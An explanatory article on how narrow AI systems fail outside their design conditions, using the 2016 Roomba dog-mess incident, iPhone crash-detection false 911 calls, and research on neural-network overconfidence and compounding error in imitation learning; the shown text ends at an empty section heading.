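# How narrow AI systems fail in situations they were not built for, from the robot vacuum onward

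## The robot vacuum that spread the mess, and the terms needed to explain it

A narrow AI system does one task, such as sorting post, reading X-rays or cleaning a floor, and cannot do anything else. It may do that task as well as a person, or better, in the conditions it was designed for. In other conditions, it often fails by continuing its usual routine, giving no sign that anything has changed, and leaving things worse than if it had done nothing.

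The standard example is a robot vacuum that drove through dog mess one night in 2016 and spread it around a family's house. The accident hurt nobody and most people found it funny, which is probably why the example has lasted. The same kind of failure can do far more harm. The Ringer (2016) discussed the vacuum alongside a fatal crash in Florida earlier that year, in which Tesla's semi-automated driving system did not register a truck as an obstacle.

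People who work on the problem disagree about what such a system needs. Some would give it more training data, so that fewer situations are new to it. Others would give it a way to detect unfamiliar situations, or restrict it to settings where they are rare. Still others think only human-like understanding would be enough. They also disagree about whether a machine is safe if it stops when it is uncertain, and whether more general systems avoid the problem or just encounter it in other situations.

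### The night in Little Rock

Jesse Newton lived in Little Rock, Arkansas, with his wife Kelly, their four-year-old son and a year-old rescue puppy, Evie. The family had set their Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum made by the American company iRobot, to clean at 1.30 every morning while they slept. Newton told the story in a Facebook post dated August 9, 2016, which PJ Media's *While a Family Innocently Slept* (2016) reproduced.

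KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral* reports that the puppy defecated on the living-room rug some time between midnight and 1.30, when the vacuum started its run. At about three o'clock the son climbed into his parents' bed, smelling of feces. BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way*, which drew on interviews with both parents, quoted Newton as saying that the mess had reached floorboards, furniture legs, carpets, rugs and toy boxes, and that the wheels had left trails 25 feet long. The vacuum was in the middle of the floor, caked in feces, with its green light on.

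Newton spent three hours cleaning. The Roomba had not broken when it ran through the mess, but he ruined it by putting it in the bathtub with its battery still inside. The retailer, Hammacher Schlemmer, offered him a new one.

Newton advised other owners to stop the vacuum immediately if it ever ran over dog mess. This is good advice because a single pass leaves only one dirty streak near the rug, and the rest of the mess he listed came from the vacuum continuing to drive.

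Other accounts support the post's central claim, though the post is comic and no doubt exaggerates in places. When the Guardian asked iRobot about the story, a spokesman replied, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot", according to Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People’s Homes*. He advised people not to schedule the vacuum if they had dogs that might make such a mess, and said the company's engineers knew of the problem but he could not promise a solution. Another owner, a neuroscientist who gave only her first name, Becca, told the Guardian it had happened to her between five and ten times in two years.

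### How a vacuum of this type sensed and moved

Press accounts do not name Newton's model. A copy of the post on a forum, *Be careful with a Roomba!* (2024), gives a price of $350 but no model, and its details deserve some caution because the copyist substituted another retailer's name. The description below therefore uses iRobot's 600 series, a common line of the period, as a stand-in. According to the owner's manual for that series, only the 650 and the models above it had scheduled cleaning, so at least some of the series could have been set to run at 1.30, as Newton's was.

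Two of the patents that iRobot listed in the manual explain most of the behaviour. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004) describes a robot with a handful of cheap sensors. When the front bumper touches a chair leg, it gives way and interrupts a light beam behind it. Four cliff sensors shine infrared light at the floor and register a drop when none comes back. iRobot warned owners that very dark floors, which reflect little light, can interfere with these sensors. Another sensor trips when a wheel hangs free. An infrared sensor on the robot's right side detects a wall at a range of about two centimetres, so that the robot can drive along it.

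The rules that turn these signals into movement are simple. The robot may begin with a spiral, in which the turning radius *r* grows with the angle θ through which it has turned:

r = aθ

Each full turn widens the curve by 2πa, and the designers chose the constant *a* so that neighbouring passes overlap. The spiral ends at the first obstacle or after a set distance. The robot then drives straight at about 0.306 metres per second. When it bumps into something, it turns away and drives straight again. After a number of bumps (roughly 5 to 15 in one version of the patent's claims), it follows a wall or a piece of furniture for a few metres, then goes back to bouncing.

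None of this requires a map. Jones and Mass explained that a robot that covers the floor in neat rows has to track where it is and where it has been, and positioning equipment good enough for that was expensive. Random driving is cheap but slow. A random robot must run about five times as long as one that never repeats itself to reliably clean 98% of an empty room. Their mixture of spirals, bounces and wall-following was meant to do better than pure chance on a processor with 256 bytes of working memory, but the robot still crossed the same patch of floor many times.

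Several such behaviours run at once, and a priority scheme decides which one controls the wheels. Escape behaviours take precedence when the sensors suggest that the robot is not moving freely, for instance when a motor keeps stalling. One escape behaviour shuts the robot off, but it was designed to respond to mechanical trouble. iRobot's manual lists similar running faults: a wheel hanging down or jammed, brushes that cannot turn, a stuck bumper, dirty cliff sensors, a flat battery. Soft matter may not trigger any of these if the wheels and brushes can keep turning.

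iRobot (2015), a specification for people who want to control a robot based on the Roomba 600 from their own computer, gives a fuller list of what the machine could register. It describes 58 packets of sensor data, some of them bundles of others, which the robot refreshes every 15 milliseconds. They cover bumps, cliffs, wheel drops, motor currents, battery temperature, distance driven and much else, but none distinguishes one substance from another. The closest is the dirt sensor's reading, a number from 0 to 255 that gives the level of dirt but not its kind. Another code, for a small wheel that measures forward progress, takes the value 2 when the wheel is too dirty to read. If the mess had reached that wheel, the code would have shown that a sensor was out of action but not why.

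Newton joked that the machine, with its green light on, looked proud of itself. On the 600 series, the light in the main button shows the state of the battery, and a separate light blinks when there is a fault. If his model worked the same way, the green light meant only that the battery had charge.

### Did the dirt sensor make it worse?

It is uncertain what the dirt sensor did that night. *Debris sensor for cleaning apparatus* (Landry, Cohen and Ozick, 2005) describes a piezoelectric element, which produces a small voltage when something hits it, mounted where the brush throws the debris it collects. The processor counts the strikes. When they are frequent, it can switch the robot to cleaning that spot, and with one sensor on each side it can steer towards the side with more debris. According to iRobot's manual, the effect is that a blue light comes on and the robot cleans "more intensely"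 in that area.

Extra passes are what an owner wants for spilled sugar, but for dog mess they would be the worst response, since the robot would work the mess into the rug and coat its own wheels and brushes before moving on. Whether that happened in Newton's living room is unknown. The sensor detects grit striking a plate, and a soft lump smearing past it may hardly have registered. Becca's experience suggests otherwise. She once found a large asterisk on the floor where her Roomba had zigzagged back and forth over the spot. That is consistent with a dirt sensor triggering extra passes, but it is one owner's recollection, and the model of her Roomba is also unknown.

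In Splinter's simpler account, the vacuum, built for dust and other small debris, did not detect the mess and drove into it. The house ends up dirty either way, because the robot treats the mess as bare floor if its dirt sensor gives no signal and as crumbs if it does.

### Every part worked

The Ringer concluded that there had been no design failure and that the vacuum had "worked as advertised". The evidence from that night supports that description. The wheels gripped, the brushes turned, and the vacuum followed its rules for covering the floor all over the house, as it did every night. The thorough coverage that made it a good cleaner also made it spread the mess so far.

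Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration only, because the accounts of the night give no running time and the speed comes from the patent, not from Newton's machine. Suppose an hour of driving at 0.306 metres per second:

0.306 m/s × 3,600 s ≈ 1,100 m

That is more than a kilometre of track in one run. In a single room of 20.8 square metres, which Jones and Mass gave as the size of a medium room, the robot would lay down about 53 metres of track for every square metre of floor. It had at most 90 minutes between 1.30 and the discovery at about three, enough for some 1,650 metres. Turns and escapes would reduce these distances, and the visible smear must have been shorter still, since wheels shed what they carry. Even so, at that speed the robot would leave one of Newton's 25-foot trails in 25 seconds.

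The Ringer was too generous to the designers. iRobot told owners in its manual not to use the device on anything wet and to supervise pets while it cleaned. The same manual offered a scheduling function, whose whole appeal is that the machine can clean with nobody watching. An owner who schedules a run for the middle of the night can hardly supervise the dog. But The Ringer has a point when it asks whether the company should next build detectors for cat vomit and spilled chili, since there is no obvious limit to what can end up on a floor.

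### The terms

A *narrow system*, such as the Roomba, is a machine or program built or trained for one task, with no competence outside it. Whether the Roomba is intelligent (iRobot's manual includes the phrase "robot intelligence") matters little here, because far more sophisticated systems can fail in the same way.

*Design assumptions* are what engineers took for granted about the setting when they wrote a device's rules. Engineers often leave them unwritten, but they can be inferred from the rules. The 600 series appears to assume at least that dirt is dry and loose, that anything that doesn't obstruct the robot is floor, that more dirt calls for more passes, and that going over the same place twice wastes time but does no damage. Jones and Mass discuss repeated passes only as a loss of efficiency, which is reasonable for dust. The puppy's mess made all four assumptions false, and the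 robot had no sensor that could have checked them.

In a system that learns, the *training distribution* plays the role that design assumptions play in a system whose rules an engineer wrote. Developers give the learning system many examples, and a procedure adjusts it until its outputs match them. The training distribution is the range of situations from which the developers drew those examples, together with how often each situation occurs. Frequency matters as much as range. If ten out of ten thousand photographs of living rooms were taken at night, the range includes night, but a system trained on them has little to go on for a run at 1.30 in the morning.

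*Generalisation* means performing correctly on cases that were not among the training examples. This is the purpose of training, since a system that could only repeat the answers it was given would be of little use. Generalising is easier when the new cases come from the same distribution (another living room, photographed by day), and developers can measure it by testing the system on examples held back from training. A system that does well on this test may still fail on other kinds of cases.

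*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use. If P_train(x) is the probability of situation x among the training examples and P_use(x) is its probability in use, the distribution has shifted whenever the two differ for some x. This can happen even when the training photographs include every kind of scene, for example if nearly all of them were taken by day but the machine works mostly at night.

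*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) describes a single input or situation unlike those a system was trained on or designed for. The boundary is seldom sharp, and a rare case is not necessarily out-of-distribution, since it may closely resemble something in the training examples.

The term "out-of-distribution" does not strictly fit Newton's vacuum. The exact product is unknown, but engineers wrote its rules by hand and stored them on a chip, so it probably had no training distribution. The dog mess was out-of-distribution only in the looser sense that it lay outside what the designers assumed. Later devices did learn from data. For example, iRobot taught its j7+ to recognise pet mess from photographs, as Apartment Therapy's *Good News* reported.

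An engineer can read a rule-based device's program, find the rule that more dirt calls for more passes, and see what the device will do with something that smears. A learned system's limits are not written out anywhere. They depend on what the training examples contained and what the system learned from them, so its developers may discover a limit only when the system crosses it.

A situation can also be new to one party and familiar to another. In the forum copy of Newton's post, the puppy had never done such a thing before, so the event was new to the family. iRobot's staff knew it as a common complaint. It was neither new nor familiar to the robot, which kept no record of earlier events to compare it with. A company can know about a hazard and still sell a machine that cannot detect it.

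A situation can be unfamiliar because a known kind of object appears in new conditions or because the kind of object is itself new. A camera-equipped vacuum that has learned to steer around power cords may meet one in conditions its training examples lacked, such as half under a curtain in poor light. The system can recognise cords, so it could give the correct answer but fails to. It may also meet a kind of object that was in none of the examples, such as The Ringer's spilled chili. If it can only choose between "cord", "pet mess" and "clear floor", every available answer is wrong, and better light will not help.

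## Why a narrow system keeps acting on input it was not built for

A robot vacuum that can label what is in front of it only as "cord", "pet mess" or "clear floor" has to apply one of the three even to spilled chili, because it has no output for "none of these". Acting on a wrong label may then lead it into situations even less like its training examples. It also usually tracks whether it is carrying out its routine, but not the harm it does. A device can have any one of these faults without the others.

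### Forced choice

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with settings that training adjusts. For each input, the network calculates one score per category. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of category k, K is the number of categories and e is about 2.718. The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities sum to one. The system picks the category with the largest probability. That probability is the system's *confidence*, which may be far from the real chance that the choice is right.

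Suppose the vacuum's network gives "clear floor" a score of 2, "cord" 0.5 and "pet mess" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so "clear floor" gets 7.39/10.04, or 74%. "Cord" gets 16% and "pet mess" 10%. Tripling the scores to 6, 1.5 and 0 keeps their order but raises "clear floor" to 99%.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −8, −9.5 and −10 would again give 74%, 16% and 10%. To the extent that a low score means a poor match, scores this low indicate an object that resembles nothing on the list, but softmax discards that information. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so an object outside the list cannot lower all of them at once. At most, it can even them out, and a system that picks the largest will still act when the split is 34%, 33% and 33%.

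A developer can add a fourth category, "something else", but then has to find training examples for it. The developer can also program the machine not to act when its confidence is below some level. This helps only if its confidence is low when the input is strange.

### Confidence far from the training examples

A neural network can become more confident as its input gets further from the data it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a large family of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If you multiply almost any input by a large enough number, the network's confidence in some category will come as close to 100% as you like.

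The proof relies on each unit in the network being either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear formula, in which each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns, and these patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line outwards from the origin never re-enters a region it has left. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

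In that last region every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories have exactly the same rates (Hein and colleagues think this hardly conceivable in a normally trained network), one score pulls away from the rest, and the gaps grow in proportion to the distance. In the vacuum example the gaps were 1.5 and 2. Ignoring the constants, the confidence at α times the original distance is

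1 / (1 + e^(−1.5α) + e^(−2α))

which gives 74% at α = 1, 99% at α = 3 and 99.99997% at α = 10. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way of toning down overconfident networks, only postpones this, since the gaps have no upper limit.

Hein and colleagues also tested the effect by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They then retrained the networks to be unsure about noise. This helped a great deal, raising the factor for the digit network to about 3 quadrillion, but scaling could still push the retrained networks to near-certainty.

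Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Their tests on unscaled pictures are closer to what a deployed system might encounter. The digit network had an average confidence of 99% on new digits and 82% on handwritten letters, although its ten possible answers included no letters. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of its own ten kinds of object, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise.

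Other kinds of classifier behave better. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all categories when the input is far from all of those examples. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for problems with two categories. All the methods it compared were fairly well calibrated on familiar data, meaning their probabilities matched how often they were right, so a test on that data would not have revealed the contrast. On out-of-distribution data, the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities regardless of the number of training examples, while statistical methods that make fewer assumptions about the shape of the data stayed around 50%.

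*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of results like Hein's. The theorem is about ReLU networks, and a network built from other units needs its own analysis.

### The drift towards a constant guess

With photographs, nearly the opposite often happens. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They then tested the networks on less and less familiar inputs, such as sketches of objects that a network had seen only in photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved closer to one fixed answer, which was usually near the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common categories, the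 outputs move towards 10% each, and confidence falls.

Kang and colleagues' explanation starts with a network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Training fits the weights to patterns common in the training examples. An unfamiliar picture matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The biases are the same for every input, so the outputs become alike. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant guess.

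Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Digits deliberately altered to mislead the network produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits. Another network estimated people's ages from their faces. When the pictures were blurred, its estimates moved towards the constant guess, as expected. When the pictures contained random specks, its estimates rose and moved away from the constant guess. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they are not sure.

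The two findings are compatible. Hein's theorem matters most when a reading can go far beyond its usual range, as a motion sensor's can. The drift is more likely with photographs, which consist of many thousands of numbers, each within its normal limits, in an unfamiliar arrangement. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues. It describes growing confidence as a problem of inputs made up of few numbers, and treats overlap in the network's last layer as the more important cause of misplaced confidence. Overlap means that different inputs end up with the same internal description. If a network has learned to recognise cords as long, thin and dark, it may give a trail of syrup the same internal description as a cord, and the softmax score will then not show that the syrup is unlike the training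 data.

The drift can also fall far short of a constant guess, which for the CIFAR-10 network in Hein's tests would mean 10% confidence. On house numbers, the network's confidence fell, as Kang's account predicts, but only from 95% to 80%.

A constant guess is not necessarily a cautious one. Suppose that 90% of the vacuum's training pictures showed clear floor. The best guess without looking is then "clear floor" with 90% confidence, and the less the network recognizes in a picture, the closer its answer will be to that guess, which sends the vacuum straight ahead. Household floors are mostly clear, so a training set that reflects them accurately will have this problem.

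### Compounding error

When a machine moves, its actions determine what it encounters next, so one error can affect what happens later, whereas a program that sorts photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next.

Developers often train such machines by imitation. They record an expert, such as a person driving a car, and train a network to choose the action the expert chose in each situation. All the examples therefore come from situations that experts get into. A good driver seldom has two wheels on the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto the road. If the trained controller makes a small mistake and drifts onto the verge, it is outside its training distribution and more likely to make another mistake.

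Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the controller departs from the expert's choice in a situation of the kind the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost. Then

J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, the extra penalty can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

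*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation for the square. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the controller cannot recover, it loses that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in total. Over 100 steps, the average loss is about 4.9 steps, roughly half of what the bound allows.

Runs vary widely around that average. About 90.5% contain no mistake, while the other 9.5% go wrong at some point and lose about 51 steps on average. A developer who watches ten runs has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes. With the same error rate, the controller would lose about 368 steps on average in a 1,000-step task, 75 times as many as in the 100-step task.

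All this assumes that the machine cannot recover from an error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on the extra cost when it can. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the controller's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. If the expert could put things right within three steps, u would be about 3, and with an error rate of 0.001 the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most 0.3. To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and his colleagues let the controller drive, asked the expert what to do in the places where it ended up, and added the answers to the training data. Some errors are harder to undo. The Roomba of 2016, for example, could not have cleaned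 its dirty wheels by changing direction.

Whether the performance gap between the controller and the expert must grow with the square of T is still in dispute. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concluded that no method can avoid this without further assumptions, even one that can question the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found assumptions that are enough: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the controller uses one rule throughout the task rather than a separate rule for each step, and the expert's rule is among those the training can find. If the training also penalises the controller heavily for giving a low probability to the expert's action, the gap grows only in proportion to T, and it need not grow at all if the total at stake is the same for long and short tasks. In tests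 on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

The results are worse for robots that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in settings that look harmless. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure cannot prevent this, so developers have to change the data or the way the robot acts. Its two remedies are to record some deliberately varied demonstrations and to have the robot commit to several actions at a time (action chunking).

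Action chunking helps in practice, but people disagree about why. A common explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested this with a controller that makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an earlier state. This controller did about as well as chunking, so making fewer decisions cannot be the whole explanation. The same paper shows that error can grow as 2^T over T steps in the worst case, so good performance on the expert's examples does not guarantee good performance over a long run. For 100 steps, 2^T is about 10^30, though a real robot's error never grows that much because walls and joints stop it first.

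The milder results are also limited because they all assume that the machine works in the same world where the expert gave the demonstrations, so the only unfamiliar situations are those created by its own actions. If the world has also changed, ε is no longer 0.001 and may be large from the first step.

### No measure of harm

Neither a system's confidence nor its accuracy in copying an expert measures how much damage a mistake does. Standard training penalizes a classifier equally for calling pet mess "clear floor" and for calling clear floor "pet mess", if it is equally confident both times. The first mistake can leave the owner with three hours of cleaning, while the second leaves a patch of dust.

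Kang and colleagues included the penalty for mistakes in a model's training. The model learned to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, a guess made without looking earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, while declining earns 0. As the pictures became stranger, the model's predictions moved towards these averages and it declined more often. A standard classifier with the same options almost never declined, because declining had never been the correct answer in its training.

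On familiar pictures the two systems scored about the same, so an ordinary test would not have shown that only one of them had a penalty for mistakes built in. The approach still depends on somebody setting the penalties beforehand, which is hard to do for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. It also gives the machine no way to find out, once it is in use, what its actions have led to.

### Crash detection on roller coasters and ski slopes

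In September 2022 Apple gave the iPhone 14 and its newer watches a feature, on by default, that detects severe car crashes and calls the emergency services. Apple said it had trained the motion algorithms on "over a million hours of real-world driving and crash record data", according to MacRumors' *Apple Collecting Feedback From Dispatchers Receiving False 911 Calls From Skiers*. The feature uses an accelerometer, a gyroscope, GPS, a barometer and a microphone, according to The Colorado Sun. When the readings look like a severe crash, the device sounds an alarm and gives the owner about 20 seconds to cancel. If the owner doesn't cancel, it calls 911 and plays a recorded message saying that the owner has been in a severe car crash and is not responding.

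Roller coasters were among the first places where this went wrong. WCPO's *iPhone 14 calls 911 when users ride Kings Island roller coasters* reports that the emergency centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 automatic 911 calls from riders' phones at the park between 18 September and 9 October 2022, including five on 1 October and five on 9 October. One came from the phone of Sara White, who was riding Mystic Timbers, a wooden coaster with a top speed of 53 miles per hour. Gizmodo Australia notes that coasters usually brake abruptly on a stretch of track at the end of the ride. A phone's motion sensors register high speed and then a sudden stop, much as they would in a collision. Dispatchers could also hear people screaming on the recordings.

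Twelve calls is a small number beside the 4,094 hang-up or silent calls that Warren County received from the park between January and 11 October of that year. Crash detection should not be blamed for those thousands. Older iPhones can call 911 when a rider squeezes the wrong buttons, and Firehouse's *iPhones, Apple Watches on OH Roller Coaster Riders Calling 9-1-1* (2023) reports 12,500 accidental calls for 2021, before the iPhone 14 existed. But unlike a silent call, a crash-detection call has an automated voice that reports a severe crash. Melissa Bour, who runs the county's emergency services, told WCPO that her staff record such a call as a crash with unknown injuries and send a police officer.

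Ski slopes produced many more calls. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, handled 71 automated crash notifications from the county's four ski areas in one weekend in December 2022, and that none involved an emergency. Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 a day, Vail about 20 and Grand County 20 to 30. If a skier in Summit County did not answer the return call, a deputy had to ask ski patrollers to check the location. Trina Dummer, the county's interim dispatch director, said the calls were diverting essential resources from people who needed them.

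The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December onwards. He estimated that they took nearly 30 hours of staff time, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. That is 11 to 12 minutes per call, in a county where only one dispatcher is on duty at a time and also looks after the jail's inmates.

Dispatchers could not ignore these calls. The week The Colorado Sun published its report, two phones called Vail's centre at the same moment, and both owners had been in a real car crash.

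The countdown was meant to catch false alarms, but it too relied on an assumption about cars. A driver who does not respond to a loud alarm after a collision may well be injured, but a skier who does not respond probably cannot hear the phone in a pocket under thick clothing. The countdown therefore failed in the same situation as the detector.

Jess Kropczynski, who teaches information technology at the University of Cincinnati, told WCPO that the feature was doing its job, in that "it found the thing it was set to find". That is a fair description, but the job was narrower than Apple's aim of getting help to injured people sooner. The phone could check only whether its readings resembled a crash and whether anybody had pressed cancel. Accounts of how the feature works describe no step that sends back word of whether responders found anyone injured, so the twentieth false call of the day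 from one slope went out just like the first.

Apple learned of the harm from dispatchers. It released software updates in late November and mid-December 2022 that changed crash detection but, as MacRumors noted, it did not specify how. The sheriff of Summit County said Apple had told him an update would reduce the calls, but his numbers had not changed. A team from Apple later visited Colorado. According to Fox Business, the resulting warning is a ten-second delay followed by a ten-second countdown with loud whoops. Apple said more improvements were on the way. Dave Rossi, the communications director in Summit County, wanted the phone to cancel the call automatically if its owner got up and kept moving, which would have given the device at least a rough indication of whether anyone was hurt.

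The detector now looks for more signs that its owner is in a car. Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* mentions a Bluetooth connection to a vehicle, how quickly Wi-Fi networks come and go, and the sound of an engine or the road. It adds that updates refined the criteria after the roller-coaster calls.

False alarms have continued, often from a different cause. The fire chief of Taché, a rural municipality in Manitoba, said his department received four crash alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026, of which only four were genuine, according to HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*. Many false alarms happen when somebody leaves a phone on the roof or boot of a car and drives off. Salaz's *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* describes the same problem in Colorado, where the department gets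 about five false alarms for every real emergency, counting alerts from phones and from cars' own systems. In July 2026 a man in Alaska dropped his phone from a four-wheeler on Kruzof Island, and state troopers, Forest Service staff and a medic went out by boat to look for a crash, according to KCAW's *Dropped cell phone triggers emergency alert on Kruzof Island* (2026).

The extra checks are unlikely to help with a phone left on a car roof, because the phone really is travelling with a car, past Wi-Fi networks and amid road noise, and really does hit the ground hard. Apple's updates may well have reduced the calls from coasters and ski slopes, but skiers who learned to switch the feature off may also have reduced them. Rides were still setting off accidental calls in 2024, when the sheriff's office that covers Disney World called them a daily challenge, according to Inside the Magic's *Hundreds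 of Disney World 911 Calls Flood Sheriff's Office* (2024). Other apps with crash detection contribute to those calls.

The feature is still useful, and the chief in Taché advises people to leave it on. An iPhone alert had recently sent his crew towards a fiery crash between two lorries on the Trans-Canada Highway before anyone called 911. But his department no longer sends a full team when the only report of a crash is an automatic phone alert.

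## First view: train on more situations

The simplest remedy for a vacuum that cannot recognise dog mess is to train it on examples. People who take this view see failures like the one in Little Rock as gaps in the training data that developers can fill. Training also lets a company build its staff's knowledge of a hazard into the machine.

There is good evidence that data alone can make a difference. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, cites 2021 work by Kärkkäinen and Joo on programs that classify faces. Programs trained on mostly white faces did worse on other faces. Programs of the same design trained on a racially balanced set did better overall and more evenly across groups. Plaut is a critic of the first view, so he has no reason to exaggerate this evidence.

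Apple's crash detector fits the same pattern. Roller coasters and ski slopes existed long before its release in 2022, and Apple could have recorded a few thousand rides and ski runs as examples of non-crashes. Even the fix that Ross and his colleagues found for compounding error was to add training data from the situations where the controller ended up.

This approach also keeps the machine working in the new situation, whereas a machine that stops whenever it is unsure leaves the job undone. Anyone can check whether the fix worked by putting the object in front of the machine.

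### Teaching a Roomba to recognise dog mess

Chantelle Darby had much the same accident as Newton nearly two years earlier. In November 2014, her Roomba ran over a foster dog's mess during the night and spread it through most of her home, according to Metz's *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop all over your house*. The family threw the robot away, bought another and ran it during the day. Eventually the dog had another accident, and the new robot ran over that too.

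Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive at the time, told Metz that the company had spent more than five years considering ways to detect waste. These included capacitive sensors, which can measure things like pressure, and sensors that detect smells. Angle did not say that iRobot had built either into a working robot. Meanwhile, it became practical to give a vacuum enough computing power to recognise objects in pictures, and iRobot chose a camera.

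The company then needed pictures, so it first bought all the realistic fake dog mess it could find on the internet. Staff then made models from Play-Doh, painted them brown and photographed them from different angles and in different lighting. They also photographed real mess, and Angle thought every employee with a pet had contributed.

Staff could place the fake waste on any rug and in any light, as often as they liked, which would be hard to do with real dog waste. But a network trained only on painted Play-Doh may learn features specific to that material, which would make real waste out-of-distribution. The photographs of waste from employees' pets presumably helped with this.

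iRobot (2021) announced the result, the Roomba j7+, on 9 September 2021, at $849 with a base that empties the robot's bin. A front camera looks at the floor ahead, and the robot steers around anything it recognises as a hazard. At launch, according to SlashGear, it could recognise only cables, docks and pet waste. Shoes and socks were to follow in a software update.

iRobot backed this with a guarantee, the Pet Owner Official Promise, whose initials were no accident. If a j7+ failed to avoid pet waste, the company would replace the robot. The terms in iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* are narrower than the slogan: the offer runs for one year from purchase, covers only the replacement robot, and applies only to solid waste from a cat or a dog. It was also available only in some jurisdictions. An owner in Newton's position would get a new vacuum but nothing for the rug or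 for three hours of cleaning.

The guarantee suggests that iRobot was confident, but it is little help in estimating the failure rate. If one buyer in 20 had claimed a replacement, the cost to iRobot would have been less than 5% of its sales, since it could replace the robots at factory cost. A company could afford that for the publicity. The word "solid" in the guarantee is more informative. It may be ordinary legal caution, but a puddle also looks quite different from a Play-Doh model, and a sick dog is one of the more likely causes of a mess at night.

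### How many pictures?

Press reports give very different figures for iRobot's training set, mostly because they count different things. In Metz's article, Angle describes hundreds of Play-Doh models. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* repeats his remark to The Verge that he did not know how many models the company had created, but that it was "many, many thousands". SlashGear reported hundreds of models and one million images, but those images covered everything from cables to socks. Security Intelligence reports that iRobot claimed to have shared more than two million images with Scale AI, a company that labels training images, but nothing connects those images with pet waste in particular.

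A few hundred models can yield thousands of pictures. For example, 300 models photographed from eight angles in five kinds of light make 12,000 images. Angle's two statements still conflict, because both were about models, but the one with the larger number was an offhand joke and deserves less weight. Neither iRobot's announcement nor its fact sheet, *Roomba j7+ Fast Facts*, gives any number. The million-image figure is therefore best read as the size of the whole collection, with pet waste an unknown part of it.

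Pictures of real homes raise privacy concerns that fake dog mess does not. iRobot collected images in people's homes between 2019 and 2022 to train its systems. *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that nearly a dozen participants came forward after the magazine investigated. One of them, Greg, had not understood that low-paid contractors outside the United States might view and label the images, and could take screenshots and share them. Filling gaps in the data means photographing unusual events in private homes, and the most unusual are often the ones people least want others to see.

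### What independent testers found

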